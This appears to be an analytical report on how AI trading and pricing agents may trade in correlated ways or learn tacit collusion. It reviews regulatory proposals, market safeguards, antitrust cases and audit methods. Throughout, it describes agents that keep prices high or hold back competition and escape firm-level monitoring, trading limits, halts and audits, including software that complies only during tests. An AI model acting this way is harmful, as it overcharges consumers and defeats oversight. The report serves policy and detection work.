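The clearest record of crowding comes from 7 to 9 August 2007, when several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large amounts at the same time. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and bet against an equal value of shares rated as expensive, so a general rise or fall in the market should hardly have affected them. The stock market as a whole looked fairly calm that week, and US share prices rose on 7 and 8 August.

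Outsiders could not see what the funds owned, so Khandani and Lo's *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* simulated a simple strategy of the same type. Every day, the strategy bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. The simulation assumed that $1 of a fund's own money supported $4 of purchases and $4 of bets against other shares, which multiplies each gain or loss by four.

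| Date | Return without borrowing | Return with borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that followed this strategy with borrowed money would have lost 25% in three days. If it had kept its positions through the fourth day, its total loss would have been only about 7%. But that was difficult, because after a 25% loss a fund has to close about a quarter of its positions to keep the same ratio of positions to capital, and its lender may insist that it do so.

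Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund closed its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. It sold the shares that similar funds owned and bought back those they had bet against. Both moves caused losses for the other funds, and some of them then closed positions too, which caused further losses. The rebound on 10 August supports this explanation, because prices should not have recovered so fast if the funds' models had been wrong about what the shares were worth.

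This began as correlated trading, not herding, because similar models and data had led the funds to similar positions. One fund's selling then moved prices, causing losses that made the next fund sell. Each fund could have looked well diversified on its own, with hundreds of shares, while sharing most of its risk with its competitors.

This evidence is indirect, however. Kyle and Obizhaeva left August 2007 out of their study of crashes because no data exist on how much the funds sold. The simulated losses show that something caused this type of strategy to lose money, and forced selling is the most plausible explanation. But the records don't show who sold first or how the selling spread from fund to fund.

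### From fixed rules to agents that adapt

Software that learns could weaken these loops or create new ones. An execution agent penalized for moving the price might learn to slow down when buyers disappear, which the 2010 program could not do. But if its training data contain few crashes, it has had little chance to learn this. Agents trained on the same data might also withdraw at the same signal, much as the simulated language-model traders all acted on the same false commentary. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, Q-learning traders responded to an unusually large price move with a burst of aggressive trading, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

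The usual tests of trading agents would probably not reveal such problems. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You et al., 2026) reviewed 80 studies that tested trading systems on past data, in simulations or in live markets, and only 47 explicitly included the cost of trading. Also, when a test replays past prices, those prices stay the same however much the agent sells. An agent tested this way could follow the 2010 program's rule and appear to sell 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes without moving the market.

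## What financial regulators propose

Most of financial regulators' proposals on AI ask each firm to control its own agents. This helps when one firm's software goes wrong, but less when agents at several firms learn to avoid competing with each other or all sell at once, because each firm's records may look normal. The proposals are mostly advice, while the binding rules are older and cover algorithmic trading in general.

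### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. In November 2024, it named four AI-related vulnerabilities that could threaten financial stability: market correlations, dependence on a few outside suppliers, cyber risks, and poor models, data or governance.

The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft from 10 June, warns that institutions relying on the same models, data or infrastructure may act alike, which could amplify herding and worsen a shortage of buyers. The draft found little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading, though some are exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders.

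The draft proposes 12 voluntary practices for financial firms. Four concern how a firm governs AI as a whole, and eight concern how it chooses, tests, secures and supervises particular systems. For example, a firm's board could ban fully automated decisions in critical parts of the business. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the draft also recommends human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size, and suggests firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees".

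The FSB published the final version on 15 October 2026. It dropped the idea of synthetic employees and asked firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists agentic AI, documentation, transparency and third-party risks as the subjects of the revisions, but not correlated behaviour.

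These practices would probably miss agents that had learned to hold back. The June draft mentions collusion between agents, but its examples are cyber-attacks and disinformation. It comes closer to the trading problem when it warns that agents may interact in unforeseen ways without colluding. However, it leaves monitoring to each firm, which sees only its own agents. An agent that had learned to hold back would earn steady profits, which its firm's performance checks would count as a success.

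One recommended practice, choosing models that suit the firm's objectives and technical needs, could even make firms' trading more alike. If every firm chooses carefully, many may pick the same leading models, and Ross and colleagues found that more capable models agreed with each other more. The FSB also asks firms to manage their dependence on concentrated suppliers, but a firm that plans well for its supplier's failure can still trade like the supplier's other clients.

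The FSB's chair has recently given more attention to the cyber risks of AI. Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, warned in August that markets remained vulnerable to a disorderly correction and urged caution about the most advanced AI models. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, describes the AI warning as one about cyber risks, so it shouldn't be read as a warning about trading agents.

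### Securities regulators and central banks

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) is an association of securities regulators. Its March 2025 report on AI in capital markets found that some members were applying existing rules to AI, while others were writing new ones. In May 2026, IOSCO added a toolkit for supervisors, which, like the report, is non-binding.

The FIX Trading Community, an industry group that maintains a common format for electronic orders, argues that existing controls on algorithmic trading also work for AI. This is right for many failures of a single program. An order for a million shares too many does the same damage whether a fixed rule or a language model produced it. But those controls are designed to catch orders that are too large, too fast or badly priced, and a trading pattern learned by programs at several firms may contain no such order.

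In April 2026, the Dutch securities regulator, the AFM, raised the possibility that self-learning systems could steer prices without colluding. An agent might learn, for instance, that a burst of buying attracts trend-followers to whom it can then sell at a higher price. EU law can treat an order as market manipulation if it is likely to give a misleading signal about supply or demand, even without intent. The US ban on spoofing, however, requires an intent to cancel the order, which is hard to attribute to an agent that nobody told to cancel. Neither rule fits an agent that buys less than it would under competition.

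In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and then act to make such periods more likely. The committee did not report that any agent had done this.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) proposed more specific remedies in a chapter of its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*. It recommended that authorities and trading venues consider whether to redesign trading halts and margin requirements for crashes driven by AI. It also wanted authorities to learn more about how non-bank firms use AI, and to map the data, models and infrastructure that firms share.

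A margin is the deposit a trader must hold against possible losses. With a 10% margin, a fund with $10 million can support a position of $100 million. If the exchange raises the margin to 15% during a crash, the same deposit supports only $67 million, and the fund has to sell a third of its position or find more cash. Raising margins before a crash therefore reduces risk, but raising them during one can add to the selling.

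The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out the UK regulator's expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Including technology providers could be valuable, because a supplier may know that hundreds of its clients trade with the same model, while each client knows only about its own use.

### Monitoring shared models

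To find correlated trading before a crash, an authority needs data from many firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025) describes the Financial Stability Board's October 2025 report on how authorities can monitor AI adoption and related vulnerabilities. The FSB used a survey of its members, interviews and public information, and examined financial firms' reliance on a small number of outside providers.

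Provider concentration is fairly easy to measure. A common index sums the squares of the providers' market shares, so it is 1 if everyone uses one provider and 0.2 if five providers have equal shares. But the index can be a poor guide to how similarly the providers' clients trade.

Suppose that 100 traders place orders of similar size, and that the correlation between two traders' orders is 0.80 if they use the same model and 0.45 if they use different ones. The 0.45 is close to the average that Ross and colleagues found between models, while the 0.80 is only an illustration. The last column gives the typical size of the average order, where 1 is the typical size of a single trader's order.

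| Models in use | Concentration index | Average correlation | Typical average order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Five models from five providers, 20 traders each | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 100 unrelated strategies | 0.01 | 0 | 0.10 |

Moving from one provider to five cuts the concentration index by 80% but reduces the typical average order by only 19%. An authority that tracked only the index would wrongly conclude that it had solved most of the problem.

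Orders would be a better indicator. Exchanges and many authorities can already see which firm placed each order, so they could calculate how often firms trade in the same direction after allowing for public news. This would detect correlated trading that no firm intended, but it would not show whether the firms copied one another or used similar models. Records of which model each firm used, and when it changed, would help to distinguish between these explanations. The FSB's June draft notes that a provider can change its model without adequate notice. Some firms may therefore not know when the model they use has changed.

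Restrained trading is harder to find in such records. The authority would have to know what each trader knew, because a small order can reflect either restraint or a weak signal. In the two-trader example of the Kyle model, each trader who receives news worth 1 buys 0.53 in a cartel and 0.71 under competition. A competing trader who received news worth 0.75 would also buy 0.53.

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

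A pre-trade limit is an automatic check on an order before it reaches the exchange. It can reject an order that is too large, is priced too far from the latest trade, or would take the firm's position above a ceiling. Another version limits how many messages a program can send per second. A US market access rule adopted in 2010 requires brokers to apply such checks, and EU rules that took effect in 2018 require them of firms that trade by algorithm.

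These limits can stop orders caused by a typing error or a program stuck in a loop, but each limit covers only one firm's orders. Suppose 40 firms may each sell up to 2,000 futures contracts a minute, and a false news report leads each firm's agent to sell 700 in one minute. Each agent stays well below its limit, but together they sell 28,000 contracts in that minute, more than seven times the average pace of the program that helped start the 2010 crash.

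Agents that collude by placing unusually small orders are even less likely to trigger a limit. A very strict limit could protect their collusion. In the two-trader example, a trader gains by breaking from the cartel and raising its order from 0.53 to 0.80. A limit of 0.60 would block most of that increase and also prevent the traders from returning to the competitive order of 0.71.

A kill switch cancels a program's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. A person can use it, or software can trigger it after a certain loss. The need for one became clear in August 2012, when a faulty software update at the US trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Stopping the orders sooner would have reduced the damage, but someone still has to sell the shares a program bought before the kill switch was used.

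A kill switch also depends on somebody noticing a problem. An agent that has learned to hold back from competing makes money, so a loss trigger won't stop it. In a crash, kill switches can make things worse if many of them act together. If ten market makers each hold $50 million of shares and each stops trading after losing $1 million, a 2% fall in the price stops all ten at once. This limits each firm's loss but removes ten buyers from the market when sellers need them.

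An exchange could reduce the risk of many firms withdrawing their quotes at the same price. It could ask firms what prices trigger a withdrawal, check how many share the same trigger, and ask some of them to shrink their quotes gradually instead. No firm can do this alone because it doesn't know its rivals' triggers.

### Trading halts

Trading halts depend on the market price, so they can respond to the combined effect of many firms' orders. In the US, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless the trading day is nearly over. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Regulators chose these levels after the 2010 crash, which did not trigger the market-wide halts then in force. The 7% halt triggered four times in March 2020.

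Individual shares have narrower limits. For a large US company, trades normally can't happen more than 5% above or below the average price of the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can sell for less than $95. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes, which gives buyers time to decide whether the price makes sense.

A trading halt works the same way whether the price move comes from a typing error, a false report or a group of agents that have learned the same flawed strategy, so no one has to identify the cause first. But it takes effect only after the price has moved a long way, and it helps only if the pause brings in buyers with different information or a different view.

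In the earlier example of false commentary, agents sell a share at 100 because they value it at 90, although it is worth 120. Suppose the price falls to 95 and trading pauses. If the agents read the same commentary during the pause, they will resume selling. Investors who have done their own research could use the pause to place buy orders, but a market of mostly similar agents may have too few such investors.

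Halts can also encourage traders to sell early. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in its main share index and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators then suspended the rule. One likely reason for the closures is that traders rushed to sell before trading stopped, though Chinese shares were already under selling pressure. A trading agent could learn to sell early by trial and error if its training included enough halts.

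Trading halts do not work against agents that collude by trading less, because prices then move less. In the two-trader example, news worth 1 moves the price by 0.67 when the traders compete and by 0.50 when they form a cartel. Collusion therefore makes a halt slightly less likely, and an authority that judged by volatility would conclude that the market had improved.

### Human approval

The FSB's triggers for human approval would have similar gaps if they depended only on transaction size. With a threshold of $5 million, 200 agents could each sell $2 million of the same share, $400 million in total, without anyone reviewing an order. Even if someone did review one, the sale and the explanation for it would seem plausible.

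A trigger based on market conditions would work better against a rush to sell. For example, a firm could require human approval for every sale after a price has fallen 3% in five minutes. If many firms did this, the reviews would slow the selling before the exchange had to halt trading. The rule should not apply to purchases, because it would slow buyers too.

The FSB says that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions is impractical as the use of agents grows, and notes that one agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal. It suggests that firms may need other AI systems to help with monitoring. Such a system could check far more decisions than a person, but if it relied on the same model or news as the trading agent, it might accept that agent's mistakes.

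### Testing agents together

EU rules already require firms to test their trading algorithms away from the live market before using them. Firms must check that an algorithm behaves as intended and does not contribute to disorderly trading. They must also run stress tests every year, including one with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months. These tests can reveal a program that crashes under heavy message traffic, but they are much less likely to reveal a problem that appears only when several firms' agents interact.

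Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, that trading algorithms based on deep learning should be tested extensively in simulated markets with many agents. He also argued that firms should hold these algorithms to strict risk and loss limits.

An authority could use this kind of test to find correlated trading fairly easily. It could give agents from 20 firms the same misleading report, record their orders and calculate how far the combined orders would move the price. It could then give each agent a different report to see whether the errors cancel out. The authority wouldn't need to know how the agents work or what their owners intended.

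To find learned restraint, the authority would have to test together the agents that actually trade against each other, with their current memories or notes. Q-learning pricing agents lost most of their collusion when they faced unfamiliar partners. If trading agents behave the same way, two that hold back together in the live market might compete normally, and so pass, when tested separately against a standard opponent. Rival firms are unlikely to share their agents and memories voluntarily.

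The test would also have to cover different market conditions. The Q-learning traders studied by Dou and colleagues traded cautiously both when there was little noise and when there was a lot, apparently for different reasons, so a test at one noise level could miss one of the causes. A simulated market has an important advantage over trading records, because the authority sets the asset's true value and knows what it has told each agent. It can therefore calculate how much competing traders would buy and compare that with what the agents do.

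A test like this could detect restraint that no firm intended. The authority would then have to decide how to respond, because limits, kill switches and halts restrict trading and can't make an agent trade more.

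## Competition law and tested remedies for high prices

Competition law mostly punishes firms for agreeing to raise prices, and charging a high price is usually legal. Two sellers may therefore break no law when their agents settle at the monopoly price without exchanging messages, even if each agent punishes the other's price cuts.

### What counts as an agreement

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes how courts have narrowed the Act's use against collusion. Rulings from 1939 and 1946 found illegal collusion without an explicit agreement, but in 1993 the Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". Courts can still infer an agreement from similar prices, but only with further evidence that the firms did not act independently.

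The main reason is practical. In a 1988 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, said it was almost impossible to design a workable remedy, because a court can't sensibly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. An order for a pricing agent to stop colluding would face the same difficulty.

EU law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so companies can break it without making a firm commitment. But the EU's Court of Justice has long held that companies may adapt to what they see their competitors doing, as long as they have no direct or indirect contact that replaces competition with cooperation. Shared software can provide that contact. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a booking system used by several travel agencies had sent them a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part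 in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Two pricing agents that only track each other's public prices exchange no such message.

UK law has the same basic requirement, but the CMA's March 2026 statement noted that in a market investigation it can remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms reached an understanding. This power suits learned collusion because it depends on how the market works rather than on what anyone intended. However, an investigation can take 18 months or more, and firms may replace their models several times before it ends. It also can't lead to fines for past prices.

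The CMA also advises firms to test how their prompts affect prices, which is sensible, and to consider adding explicit instructions against collusion. Such instructions could backfire, since they raised prices with one of the models described earlier.

### RealPage

The best-known US case about pricing software concerned landlords' use of RealPage and did not depend on agents learning to collude. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), landlords gave RealPage confidential data on leases, renewals and vacancies, and its software used the data to recommend rents to their competitors. The government treated this as two kinds of illegal agreement, one to share the data and another to use software that aligned the landlords' pricing. It also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

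The government sued in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are:

- When recommending a rent, the software can't use competing landlords' nonpublic data, with limited exceptions.
- RealPage can train its models on nonpublic data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases.
- The models can't use such data to estimate effects for areas smaller than a state.
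- Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.
- A monitor checks compliance for three years, which the government can extend.

Newsday reported that RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing under this deal. RealPage's lawyer told ProPublica that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Renters did receive money from settlements of separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 landlords. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court approved those settlements in October 2026.

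Some government claims remain. A federal judge ruled that five attorneys general could seek fines and injunctions but not compensation for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge in the District of Columbia's case has cancelled the March 2027 date for its jury trial.

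The federal settlement covers confidential data and software features that align prices, but it does not prevent a landlord's AI agent from reading competitors' public listings and learning to keep rents high. Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, objected to this gap and told Common Dreams that fixing prices with public data "is still price fixing". He is right if the landlords have agreed to use the software that way, but if each landlord runs its own agent, there may be no agreement to prosecute.

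In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one agent was not given its rival's past prices. They see this as support for the theory behind the RealPage case. But competitors in a real market can often look up each other's past prices, so the result is weak evidence about confidential leases.

### State laws on shared pricing software

California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. The law bans using one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it separately bans coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. The law also makes it easier to bring a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent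 action.

New York's law covers only residential rents but goes further. It bars landlords from knowingly or recklessly following recommendations from software that combines data from several landlords, even if the data are public. This closes the gap that Hepner described, at least for landlords who share a vendor.

Neither law clearly covers two sellers that separately use language models. If both use the same model and give it each other's prices, the model might fit California's definition of a common pricing algorithm, but a court would still have to find a conspiracy or coercion. If the sellers use different models and share no data, the definition probably would not apply.

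### Banning algorithms by what they do

In his 2018 paper, Harrington proposed making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves, whether or not the firms communicated. Researchers would first run learning algorithms in simulated markets until some pairs colluded and others competed. They would then look for properties that appeared only in the colluding pairs, such as a rule that punishes price cuts. Finally, they would test whether banning those properties lowered prices without preventing useful pricing.

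This would make enforced collusion illegal even if nobody had planned it. It would not help when high prices come from poor learning.

Enforcing the ban would also be difficult. Hartline and colleagues point out that reading source code requires experts, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network. An authority could instead feed the algorithm sample data, but it could try only a tiny fraction of the situations that might arise. A firm could also design its software to comply with the ban only during tests, as Volkswagen did with the software controlling its cars' emissions.

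Language models make the ban harder to define. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, any manager might have written the prompt that led to the highest prices, so an authority could hardly ban it.

*Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025) reports a small test in which two Gemini agents each chose how much of two products to make. When the prompt emphasised efficiency, the agents split the products between them within two rounds. With a prompt to dominate and undercut their competitor, they had only partly specialised after five rounds. Jain and Kiran conclude that firms should disclose their pricing prompts.

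Only one ten-round run is described for each prompt, so the difference could be chance. Some specialisation may also be efficient. Disclosure would still help investigators reproduce a firm's set-up in a simulation, but they could not use it to identify harmful prompts, because the same words affect different models differently.

### Auditing prices for missed profit

Hartline and colleagues propose auditing the prices a firm charged against Hartline's preferred standard of competitive behaviour. The audit measures what economists call regret, the extra profit the firm could have made by charging different prices.

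The simplest test compares the firm's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. This can miss collusion when demand changes. Suppose a firm has no costs and can charge any whole number from 2 to 6. In periods 1 and 2, its rival charges 6, and the firm sells 18 − 2 × its price. In period 3, demand is lower, and the firm sells 20 − 5 × its price, or nothing if the price is 4 or more. The firm knows this in advance and charges 6, 6 and 2.

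| Price charged | Profit in period 1 | Profit in period 2 | Profit in period 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 28 | 28 | 20 | 76 |
| Always 3 | 36 | 36 | 15 | 87 |
| Always 4 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Always 5 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Always 6 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 72 |
| The firm's own prices (6, 6, 2) | 36 | 36 | 20 | 92 |

No fixed price would have earned more than the firm's 92, so the firm passes the test. But it would have earned 100 if it had charged 5 whenever it charged 6, which is 8 more in total, or 2.67 per period. Hartline and colleagues therefore look for the best replacement for each price separately. The firm can still charge less on quiet days, which is ordinary business, but it can't use the profit from those days to hide a price that is too high on other days.

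A real audit has four steps:

1. **Estimate the missing sales.** The records show only what the firm sold at the price it charged. The algorithm therefore has to choose prices partly at random and record the probabilities. If it had a one-in-ten chance of charging 5, the auditor counts the sales at that price ten times, to stand in for the times it charged something else.
2. **Calculate the regret.** For each price the firm used, the auditor finds the replacement that would have added the most profit, then adds up the gains.
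3. **Allow for unknown costs.** The auditor repeats the calculation for every plausible unit cost and keeps the lowest result.
4. **Compare with a threshold.** The auditor adds a margin for statistical error, and the firm fails if the total is too high.

The original method required the algorithm to try every price occasionally. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. If the firm would never charge a particular price, the auditor assumes it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it might have charged. This assumption gives the highest estimate of regret consistent with the data, so a firm that experiments too little may fail the audit for lack of evidence.

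### When the auditor doesn't know the firm's costs

The third step protects firms with high costs, but it also creates false negatives. In periods 1 and 2 of the example, the firm would have earned 40 at a price of 5 instead of 36 at a price of 6. If each unit had cost it 2, both prices would have earned 24. An auditor who had data from only those two periods and considered a cost of 2 plausible would therefore pass the firm. Data from the quiet day would help the auditor, because a firm with that cost would have made no profit by charging 2 and should have charged 3.

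Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with two Q-learning sellers whose unit costs were 0.10 and 0.20. The sellers usually ended at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, although the highest-profit competitive outcome was 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost, the estimated regret was about 0.012, so an audit with a threshold of 0.006 would have flagged the seller. But if the auditor allowed for a cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to about 0.003. The seller then passed without lying about its costs, because its prices happened to look competitive for a firm with higher costs. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating costs more closely, or requiring pricing software to log the costs that firms enter.

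The audit also needs a lot of data. Suppose an algorithm has ten possible prices up to 1 and charges each at least 5% of the time. The 2025 paper's formula then requires about 290 million rounds to pass firms with a regret of up to 0.05 and fail those with a regret of 0.1, with 95% confidence in each case. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and the simulation used only a million rounds, but most shops couldn't collect even that much data.

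Unlike a ban on punishment, the audit can detect high prices caused by either enforcement or error, because both involve giving up profit in the current period. It can also fail a firm that simply has bad software. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available. That may be fair for a large online retailer, but it would be a heavy burden for a small shop that asks a chatbot for prices.

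### Warnings, penalties and a new competitor

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the two-firm pricing game, using the two prompt endings from Fish and colleagues. Each combination had seven runs. The table gives averages over the last 50 of 300 periods.

| Remedy | Price with first ending | Price index with first ending | Runs above the competitive price, first ending | Price with second ending | Price index with second ending |
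|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | −0.04 |
| Penalty for high prices | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | −0.09 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | −0.57 |

The warning told agents that someone was monitoring the market. It lowered prices with the first ending, but prices in most runs stayed above the competitive level. A firm could also remove such a warning from its prompt, and an authority might not find out.

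The penalty reduced an agent's reported profit when prices were above the competitive level. Each firm's overcharges accumulated, and the chance of having to pay for them rose with the average price. Garra based the penalty on Harrington's earlier model of how cartels respond to fines. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine does not, because it is the same however much the cartel charges.

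The agents' data showed lower profits at high prices but did not mention the penalty, so the penalty could work whether high prices came from the threat of a price war or from poor decisions. But the simulated regulator had the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which a real authority would have to estimate from uncertain costs and demand. It also imposed the penalty immediately. Renters in the RealPage class actions began suing in late 2022 and waited until October 2026 for approval of the settlements. An agent that learns from the past 100 periods of profits would not link such a late payment to the prices that caused it.

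The third seller had the largest effect, although it chose random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47 and did not try to undercut anyone. Adding a seller also lowers the competitive price, here from 1.47 to about 1.38, but that explains only 0.09 of the 0.40 fall in price with the first ending. The random prices may also have made it harder for the two agents to follow each other, but the experiment can't separate that effect from ordinary competition.

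Garra notes that the price gap between the two prompt endings was no longer statistically significant under any of the remedies. With seven runs per group, this is weak evidence that the gap disappeared. Under the penalty, prices were still 0.08 higher with the first ending.

### Marketplaces that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can encourage competition by deciding which sellers its customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied this in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), using theory and simulations with Q-learning agents. Their simplest rule gives more exposure to the sellers with the lowest prices.

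The two-firm pricing game shows why this may not be enough. Suppose the marketplace shows each customer only the cheapest seller, or picks one at random if prices are equal. The sellers' best joint price is then 1.80, at which each earns 0.276. A seller that cuts its price by a cent is shown to everyone and earns 0.552, so undercutting now doubles its profit instead of raising it by 22%. But competition under this rule pushes prices down to cost, so sellers also lose more profit in a price war. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion therefore rises only from 0.39 to 0.50, and most experiments use 0.95.

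If the sellers still collude, the rule leaves customers worse off. They pay 1.80 instead of 1.925 but see only one product, and their average gain from the market falls from 0.33 to 0.29.

A stronger rule also rewards past price cuts. Suppose a seller that has undercut its rival keeps its place until the rival's price is at least 0.35 lower. After the first cut, the seller can reduce its price to 1.34, and the rival would have to charge 0.99, which is below its cost, to replace it. The seller then earns 0.317 per period, more than the 0.276 it earned from colluding, so the usual punishment no longer deters it. Johnson and colleagues' simulations likewise suggest that the largest gains may require rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

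These rules make undercutting more profitable, so they work best against collusion that depends on the threat of retaliation. They may also help an agent learn by trial and error that a lower price is more profitable, but only if the agent tries one. Keppo and colleagues point out that researchers designed these rules for Q-learning agents, and that language-model agents raise different problems. The rules also require a marketplace that controls what customers see, so they wouldn't affect prices at petrol stations. Even where the rules could work, a marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices.
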